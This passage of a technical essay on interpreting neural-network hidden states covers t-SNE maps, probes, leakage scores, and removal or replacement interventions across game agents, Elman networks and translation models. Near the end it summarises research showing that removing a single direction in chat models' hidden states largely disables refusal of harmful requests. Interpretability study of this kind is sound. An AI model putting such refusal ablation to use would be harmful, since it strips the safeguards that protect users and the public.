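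Fu and colleagues' main finding is that a model can predict frames well without learning good latent actions. A simplified comparison model had the lowest reconstruction error during training. But a linear probe predicting a robot's actions in a block-pushing task had a squared error of 0.103 with that model and 0.031 with ACT-LAM. So a low prediction error is no reason to trust a t-SNE map. Fu and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to the settings they tested.

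Any of these papers could run the simple check of colouring the same vectors in two ways. In the camera-angle study from the previous section, Jeong, Chun and Kim measured how well both the angles and the movements mixed among each vector's neighbours. A map coloured only by movement could have looked convincing even if each cluster contained a separate set of movements for every camera.

In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) compare several models on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They give every model the same transitions and colour each map by the true action. On their own model's map, several actions, including the movement directions, form distinguishable regions with some overlap. They argue that this overlap is expected because the recorded action is the player's command, which doesn't always match what happens on screen. A blocked move is labelled as movement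 but changes almost nothing, and the picture can change for other reasons during a no-op. A perfect match with the commands would be suspicious, because the model is given only the pictures.

They also look up nearest neighbours in the original space. For a given movement of a robot arm, the three closest latent actions in their model came from similar movements, often with different objects. The other models more often confused the movement with other features of the scene. These are selected examples rather than a measurement. As with hidden states, the search should exclude neighbours from the same video.

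Using the neighbours to choose an agent's actions is a stronger test of them. Ayalew and colleagues' agents predict a latent action, find the nearest latent action in a small set of labelled videos, and perform its true action. This would fail if neighbours did not tend to share actions. Over 200 random worlds, the agent collected wood in 86% of runs with their model and 35.5% with LAPO, compared with 25% for random play.

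### Transplanting latent actions into other scenes

The most direct way to separate an action from its scene is to move it to another scene. Ayalew and colleagues infer a series of latent actions from one video, then give them to the forward model with the first frame of a different video. In their robot example, the arm soon moved as it had in the source video, despite starting from a different position. The objects moved differently because they were in different places. If the latent actions had contained the source picture, parts of the source scene would have appeared in the new video.

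Because one convincing example is weak evidence, they also developed a leakage score. They group transitions by true action, apply each latent action to the other scenes in its group, and compare the prediction errors with those in the original scene. A score near 0 means that a latent action works equally well in other scenes, while a vector that simply contains the next frame scores 1.

This score can be misleading by itself, because if the forward model doesn't use the latent action, transplanting it changes nothing and the leakage is close to 0. The researchers therefore also measure, in decibels, how much worse the predictions become when random latent actions replace the inferred ones. The table gives both measures for LAPO, CoMo (another model with continuous latent actions) and CLAW.

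| Game | Loss with random latent actions: LAPO | CoMo | CLAW | Leakage: LAPO | CoMo | CLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 9.14 dB | 7.43 dB | 8.31 dB | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Climber | 4.90 dB | 5.59 dB | 5.83 dB | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Jumper | 5.91 dB | 6.91 dB | 9.07 dB | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Ninja | 5.27 dB | 7.32 dB | 9.02 dB | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

All three forward models depend on their latent actions, which also contain some information about the scene. A fourth model, AdaWorld, had a leakage of only 0.01 in Crafter, but replacing its latent actions with random ones lowered its performance by just 0.15 dB, so it hardly used them.

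CLAW leaks less than LAPO, though in Jumper the difference is tiny. CLAW has no codebook. Instead, part of its training includes a second prediction task, in which the forward model receives the latent action without the current frame and the inverse model is penalised if the prediction succeeds.

Climber, Jumper and Ninja are also among the games where LAPO's maps were fragmented. The leakage there fits the explanation that LAPO's latent actions describe newly visible parts of the level. To test this properly, we would need the same scores for games with clear clusters, such as Miner or BigFish. Some of the measured leakage may also be harmless. If a wall blocks "right" in one scene but not in another, a latent action that correctly records "no movement" in the first will give a bad prediction in the second.

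### Judging LAPO's claim step by step

There is some evidence that the maps show stable groups in the seven Procgen games where the maps are clear (claim 1). LAPO's figure has only one map per game, so it doesn't test stability. But ACT-LAM, which has a different architecture, produced separate clusters for the four directions in BigFish, and none of the four datasets that Fu and colleagues list for its pre-training comes from Procgen. This is a harder test than repeating LAPO with another random seed, although both maps used UMAP and omitted the no-ops.

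The original vectors probably form groups (claim 2), but the maps don't measure this. Methods with a codebook commonly pull vectors towards its entries during training, so quantisation may have created some of the groups. It can't have created all of them, because BigFish had even more clusters without it. Comparing the unquantised vectors with a single Gaussian cloud would be an easy check of whether these clusters are real.

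The match with the true actions (claim 3) has the best support, because the decoder needed fewer than 256 labels. This support covers only games where the player causes most of the change. With moving backgrounds, LAPO's latent actions predicted the true actions much less well, and some clusters on the cheetah map had no clear match.

It is harder to say whether training produced the match (claim 4). Fechner and colleagues found that the probe error more than doubled when they removed the outline from MaskLAM's training objective and kept the rest of the model. What the model learns to predict therefore strongly affects the match. But this result doesn't show how much of the separation on LAPO's maps existed before training. A character that moves left changes the picture differently from one that moves right, and an untrained inverse model might already separate the two. The main results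 of the LAPO paper don't include a map from an untrained model or a map of the plain differences between frames.

The losses of 4.90 to 9.14 dB show that LAPO's forward model uses the latent actions. For the game Miner, Schmidt and Jiang also generated a predicted next frame for each cluster, and these frames illustrate the corresponding moves. This suggests that the network uses the distinction between actions (claim 5), but the leakage scores show that it also uses other information from the vectors. A decisive test would be to transplant several hundred "left" and "right" vectors into new levels and count how often the predicted character moves in the intended direction.

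## Hidden states, and whether the network uses the groups

A network can encode a category in its hidden states without using it. It *encodes* the category if someone can read the category from the hidden state, and it *uses* the category if changing that part of the state changes what the network does. Maps, silhouette scores and linear probes all measure encoding. Claim 5 is about use, so testing it requires interfering with the network while it runs.

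In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that its hidden states encode. They removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states and measured how much BERT's word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. This matters for the best-known cases of clusters in hidden states, because nearly all of them rest on evidence that the network encodes the groups, not that it uses them.

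### Elman's nouns and verbs

Researchers were clustering hidden states long before t-SNE. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network with memory to predict the next word in a stream of about 27,000 words. The stream consisted of 10,000 program-generated sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", drawn from a 29-word vocabulary. Each word was a one-hot vector, so all the input codes were equally far apart. At each step, the 150 hidden units received the current word and a copy of their own previous activations.

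After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream once more and saved the hidden state at every word. He then averaged the states for each word, which gave 29 vectors, and arranged these in a tree by repeatedly joining the closest ones. The tree's main division was between verbs and nouns. The verbs split by whether they take an object, and the nouns split into animate and inanimate, with humans apart from animals and breakable things apart from food.

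The network had learned its task reasonably well. Nobody can predict the next word in such a stream with certainty, so Elman compared the network's outputs with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 means identical proportions.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already found something similar with strings from an artificial grammar. Their clusters reflected the whole path through the grammar so far, as far as it mattered for predicting the next symbol. A follow-up, *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried many measures of similarity between hidden states and found much the same groups with each. The groups seemed to be implicit in the statistics of the sequences. So, as with the StarCraft II races, part of the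 tree was predictable from counts of neighbouring words.

### What averaging does to the groups

In a footnote, Elman passes on a warning from Tony Plate that averaging alone might produce such groups, even in a network that has learned nothing. A hidden state depends on the current word and the words before it. In Elman's sentences, "man" and "woman" follow much the same mixture of words, while "chase" always follows a noun. Averaging a word's hidden states over hundreds of occurrences cancels out the differences between individual sentences and leaves the effect of the word's typical context. Words of the same class have similar typical contexts, so their averages are close.

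To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that in an untrained network a difference in the current word adds 1 to the squared distance between two states, random variation in context adds 4, and the difference between the typical contexts of nouns and verbs adds 1. Each word occurs about 940 times, so averaging its states removes almost all of the random variation.

| Distance between | Single occurrences | Averages per word |
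|---|---|---|
| Two occurrences of the same word | 2.00 | – |
| Different words, same class | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Different words, different class | 2.45 | 1.41 |

Words of the other class are only 10% farther away than words of the same class when single occurrences are compared, but 41% farther away when averages are compared. A tree of 29 averages can therefore separate nouns cleanly from verbs even when the individual states overlap heavily.

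Elman checked this by clustering all roughly 27,000 individual states. The tree was the same, except that each word's branch continued into its separate occurrences, and no occurrence was in another word's branch. So averaging did not create the groups, but this does not establish that training did. In the invented example, the distances between single occurrences already rise in the right order, from 2.00 to 2.24 to 2.45, even though nothing has been learned. The right comparison would be a tree from the same network before training.

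In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with "zog", a word the trained network had never encountered, and ran new sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman compares this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its position in a sentence. The result also shows how strongly context alone can determine a word's place in the tree, which was Plate's concern.

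The tree doesn't show whether the network uses a general distinction between nouns and verbs. Information from the input can reach the output only through the hidden units, so their states must contain whatever determines the predictions. But the network could make the same predictions using 29 separate responses, one per word, that happen to be similar.

### Predicted value on a map of Space Invaders

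t-SNE maps of game-playing agents became popular after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained networks to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. Their method, the deep Q-network or DQN, estimates for each available action how much reward will follow, with later rewards counting for less. It then usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The highest estimate is also the predicted value of the current state.

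The researchers let the agent play Space Invaders for two hours and made a t-SNE map of its last hidden layer, coloured by predicted value. States with similar predicted values lay close together. Some neighbouring screens looked quite different, for example near the end of a level, when the defensive bunkers hardly matter.

Here the colour is not a hidden category at all. The last hidden layer has 512 units, and the estimate for action a is a weighted sum of their activations h plus a constant:

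Q(a) = wₐ · h + bₐ

Training adjusts the whole network so that these sums match the rewards that follow, so it directly shapes this layer to make value easy to read. But colours would vary smoothly even in an untrained network coloured by its own predictions, because if two states are a distance d apart in this layer, their estimates for action a can differ by at most d times the length of wₐ. With weight vectors of length 2, states that are 0.1 apart differ in predicted value by no more than 0.2.

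States with equal values may be far apart, so the rule does not work in reverse. The games have at most 18 actions, so at least 494 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on any estimate. The grouping of different-looking screens is therefore somewhat informative, although the figure shows only selected examples. Colouring the map by something the network did not compute from the same vectors, such as the number of enemies left, would be a better test of a hidden category.

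Value in this layer also shows why "use" needs a precise definition. Pushing a hidden state in a direction that raises the estimate for every action by 5 raises the predicted value by 5, but the best action stays the same. The network computes the overall value of a state, and training depends on it, but during play the agent's choice depends only on the differences between the estimates. A test would therefore find an effect if it measured the predicted value, but not if it measured the agent's moves.

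### A model of behaviour built from the map

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used t-SNE maps to describe how an agent plays. They recorded 120,000 states from a DQN in each of three games, reduced the 512 activations to 50 principal components and ran t-SNE. Colouring the points by features such as the ball's position suggested what the groups meant. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, one set of groups covered states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the wall, and another covered later states, in which the ball bounced around above the bricks.

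They then automated the description with an algorithm that divided the states into 15 to 25 clusters, counted the moves between clusters, and treated each move as a skill, such as "dig the tunnel". This gives a small diagram of the agent's strategy. However, the algorithm clustered the two t-SNE coordinates and the predicted value rather than the hidden states themselves, so any false gap on the map could become a boundary between clusters. The researchers also tried the original activations but chose the map because it was fast and gave "nice results".

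As a check, they compared the chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none of the random models scored better on any of their four criteria. This is a weak test, because the criteria favour clusters that the agent stays in for a long time, and the algorithm kept neighbouring time steps together. When states are assigned at random to 20 equal clusters, the agent changes cluster at 95% of its steps. Almost any division that keeps neighbouring time steps together would score better than that, including one that cuts each game into consecutive pieces.

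In a more demanding experiment, the researchers built the model from 100 games and applied it to 60 others. They estimated separate transition probabilities from the best and the worst of the 100 games, then followed each new game and "ejected" the agent once its moves between clusters looked more like those of the bad games. The games without an ejection had an average reward 36% above the overall average in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The clusters therefore carry information about how a new game will go. But the gain came from leaving out bad games, and the agent played no better. Predicted value, one of the three inputs, may also account for most of this result, and repeating the experiment without the map coordinates would test that.

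Seaquest is a good candidate for testing whether the network uses the groups. The player steers a submarine, has to surface for air, and loses a life by surfacing without a rescued diver on board. States with a diver on board formed their own groups on the map. Zahavy and colleagues saw that when oxygen ran low, the agent surfaced if it had a diver and otherwise stayed just below the surface. Yet having a diver did not raise the predicted value, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. The agent seems to use the distinction for one decision and ignore it elsewhere, but Zahavy and colleagues inferred this from watching it play and did not alter the hidden states.

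### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) combined a t-SNE map with two other kinds of measurement. The agents played Capture the Flag in teams of two in a version of the shooter Quake III Arena, and won more often than strong human players. On a map of one agent's hidden states, the points grouped by combinations of conditions such as who held the flags, which type of room the agent was in and whether it was waiting to re-enter the game.

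The researchers then trained linear probes on 4.5 million moments of play to answer 200 yes-or-no questions about the past, present and near future, such as "Do I have the flag?" They kept whole episodes together when splitting the data, which mostly avoids the problem with successive time steps. For detecting when both flags were away from their bases, the area under the ROC curve was 0.91, compared with 0.70 for a baseline agent trained by self-play. So the difference in training mattered, though the baseline also scored well above 0.50, the level expected from guessing.

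They also found single units that tracked a situation, including one that was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag. This information was spread over many units after 45,000 games and concentrated in that one unit after about 200,000. To count as "distinctly selective", a unit had to identify a situation correctly in more than 97% of 450,000 time steps using a single threshold. The 97% standard is easy to meet for rare situations. If a situation occurs in 2% of the steps, always answering "no" is correct 98% of the time.

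Jaderberg and colleagues describe the concepts as emerging spontaneously, because nobody trained the agents to report them. But the agents could easily get the information from their inputs. The game displays the status of the flags on the screen, and indoor rooms are coloured by type, with a red base, a blue base, grey empty rooms and yellow corridors. The network also receives its previous reward as an input, and a teammate picking up the flag is one of the 13 events that can produce a reward. An agent that remembers this signal has a good clue that its teammate holds the flag. The network still had to learn to keep this information, which goes beyond reading the display, but it did not have to discover a concept that its inputs left unmarked.

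The map, the probes and the search for selective units all leave the agent unchanged, so they can't show whether it uses what they find. A unit that responds only when a teammate holds the flag may not affect how the agent plays. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor predictor of how much the network depended on it. The Capture the Flag agents could be tested the same way, by holding the teammate unit at its average activation during play and counting how often the agent still escorts or defends a flag carrier.

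### A shared language in a translation network

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), a single network translated between several languages, including pairs it had not been trained on. After training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, for example, it could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. The researchers asked whether it had formed an interlingua, a representation of meaning that does not depend on the language.

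"Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System: Enabling Zero-Shot Translation" examined a network trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. The researchers took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and ran all six possible translations of each, which gave 444 translations and 9,978 time steps. At each step they saved the context vector, a weighted sum of the network's states for the words of the source sentence. A three-dimensional t-SNE map of these vectors had well-defined clusters, each made up of translations of the same sentence. The paper presents this result under the heading "Evidence for an Interlingua".

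Some of this grouping is unavoidable. Each source sentence was translated into two languages, and the network's input was identical in both cases except for a marker naming the target language. The six translations of a sentence therefore form three pairs, and the two members of each pair are almost certain to lie close together. More importantly, sentences from different source languages also shared a cluster. But the paper's example is about the stratosphere extending from 10 km to 50 km, and numbers and units may look alike in all three languages. A stricter test would check whether each sentence is closer to its own translation than to other sentences with the same numbers and names.

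Another map in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In the network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, a large region contained mainly translations from Portuguese to Spanish, a direction the network had not been trained on. The farther a translation's vectors were from those of the same sentence in a trained direction, the worse the translation tended to be. The correlation was −0.42, so distance accounted for about 18% of the variation in quality.

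The network's translations for language pairs it was not trained on are some evidence that it uses the groups. It had learned to write Spanish only from English sentences, but it could also do so from the vectors of Portuguese ones. On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, its direct Portuguese-to-Spanish translations scored 21.62. A network trained on that pair scored 31.50, and translating through English with separate networks scored 30.91. In a larger system, Spanish-to-Japanese translation scored 9.14 directly and 18.00 through English. The representation is shared well enough to be usable, especially between related languages, but it loses more quality than a language-neutral one would.

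Later measurements in the original space support this more limited reading. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, compared hidden states in a translation model for 103 languages. The states clustered by linguistic similarity, so they still carried information about the source language. The representation of a source sentence also depended on the target language, which would not happen with a true interlingua.

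### Removing a category from the hidden state

The most direct test of use is to delete the category and observe what changes. Suppose the delivery robot's hidden states form a group with a parcel and a group without one. We subtract the average state of one group from that of the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. To remove the category, we set the position of every state along u to the same value m, the average over all states:

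h′ = h − (u · h − m)u

If the positions average 3 with a parcel and −1 without one, and both are equally common, m is 1. A state at 3.4 then moves back by 2.4, and its components at right angles to u don't change. The two groups now have the same average, so a linear probe trained in the usual way can no longer separate them. A full test has five steps.

1. **Choose the behaviour beforehand.** For the robot, this could be whether it turns towards the delivery point. Also choose something that should not change, such as how often it hits a wall.
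2. **Find the direction on one half of the episodes** and run the test on the other half.
3. **Check that the removal worked.** Train a new probe on the altered states. If it still finds the category, a lack of effect on behaviour means nothing.
4. **Run the network with and without the removal** from the same starting situations, applying it at every time step.
5. **Repeat with random directions.** If the real direction has a larger effect than each of 99 random ones, the p-value is 0.01.

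Removing a random direction is a fair comparison only if it moves each state as far as removing the real direction did. Usually it moves them much less. In a state of 256 numbers, a random direction contains on average 1/256 of the variance, or 0.4%, while a direction that separates two clear groups might contain 10%. Removing the separating direction then moves the states about five times as far, and a change that large may disturb the network regardless of what information is removed. Removing another category of similar strength, such as day and night, is also a useful comparison.

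### Moving a state from one group to the other

Removal can show that behaviour gets worse, but many kinds of damage make behaviour worse. Replacement makes a more specific prediction: if a state from group A moves to group B, the network should do what it normally does in B. The simplest version adds the difference between the two group averages to the state:

h′ = h + (average of B − average of A)

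In Elman's network, A could be the states after a noun that begins a sentence, and B the states after a verb that takes an object. Moving a state from A to B should then change the predicted next words from verbs to nouns. If they became a random mixture, the move would have broken the prediction without changing the category.

The Seaquest agent would allow a similar test. Suppose, with invented figures, that at low oxygen the agent surfaces in 90% of cases with a diver and 5% without one. If moving states without a diver into the diver group raises the 5% rate to 80%, the move transfers (80 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 88% of the natural difference. If random moves of the same length raise the rate only to 8%, they transfer 4%. The opposite move, from "diver" to "no diver", should keep the agent below the surface.

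Another option is to copy a whole hidden state from one run into another, as researchers did with latent actions to see whether they carried over to new scenes. A copied state is one the network has produced, whereas a shifted state may be unlike any it produces. But copying also brings in every other difference between the runs. If the copied state comes from a moment with less oxygen as well as a diver, the agent might surface because of the oxygen. The two states should therefore come from situations that match in everything except the category, as far as the data allow.

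### Misleading results

A direction can affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to its category. It may also carry a correlated distinction. For example, if parcels are more common by day, the parcel direction may also encode day versus night. As with rival labels, researchers can address this by computing the direction separately for day and for night, or by using cases that go against the correlation, such as parcels at night.

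Searching for the direction with the largest effect can make a network appear to use a category when it doesn't, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose a state has only two numbers. The first is 1 in category B and −1 in category A, but later layers don't use it. The second strongly affects the output but is always 0 in normal operation. The network therefore doesn't use the category. Now take an A state, (−1, 0), and move it along the diagonal halfway between the two axes until its position on that diagonal matches a B state's. The result is (0, 1). The output changes because the intervention activated the second number, which makes the category appear to be in use. Moving the state along the difference between the group averages would correctly have no effect, because that difference lies only along the first number. Checking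 whether each number in the altered state is within its normal range also reveals the problem here.

Null results can be equally misleading, because a network may store the category twice and use the second copy when the first is removed. It may also read the category again from the input. If an experimenter deletes the status of the flags from a Capture the Flag agent's memory, the agent can recover it from the display at the next observation, a fifteenth of a second later. The experimenter then has to delete it at every step, and possibly from several layers. The status would still be visible on the screen, so a fair test of memory would hide the display too.

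The category may also matter only in rare situations. Whether the submarine carries a diver is irrelevant until the oxygen runs low, so an average over the whole game could hide a large effect. Removing one direction also leaves any curved arrangement in place. If one group forms a ring around the other and both have the same centre, their averages are equal, so the difference between them gives no direction to remove. For a null result to support the claim that the network does not use the category, a new probe, preferably nonlinear, must fail on the altered states, and the test must include situations where the category should matter.

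### From groups to interventions in language models

Studies of language models now often include both kinds of test. The best-known example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which compared the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction between the averages largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the models use the direction than a drop in performance would be.

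This result doesn't settle what the direction means. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a group of "harmful" states is almost the same as a group of "about to refuse" states, and a map coloured by either label would look convincing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the last word of the instruction, but by refusal at the end of the markers that follow the instruction, just before the reply.

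They then moved states along each direction. Moving the states along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. The two directions could be told apart because the experiment measured judgments of harm as well as refusals. Both directions affect refusal, so a test of refusal alone could easily have led to treating them as one category.

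The study of reasoning by Mehrafarin and Konstas went in the opposite order, from intervention to grouping. Their probes predicted whether a copied hidden state had led to a correct answer. Because these labels came from an intervention, they are tied more closely to behaviour than labels taken from the input would be. But a copied state contains everything the model held at that moment, perhaps including the answer itself, so the intervention alone doesn't show whether the direction found by the probe matters. To test that, one could take states that led to wrong answers, move them along that direction, and compare how many answers become correct with how many do after random moves of the same length.
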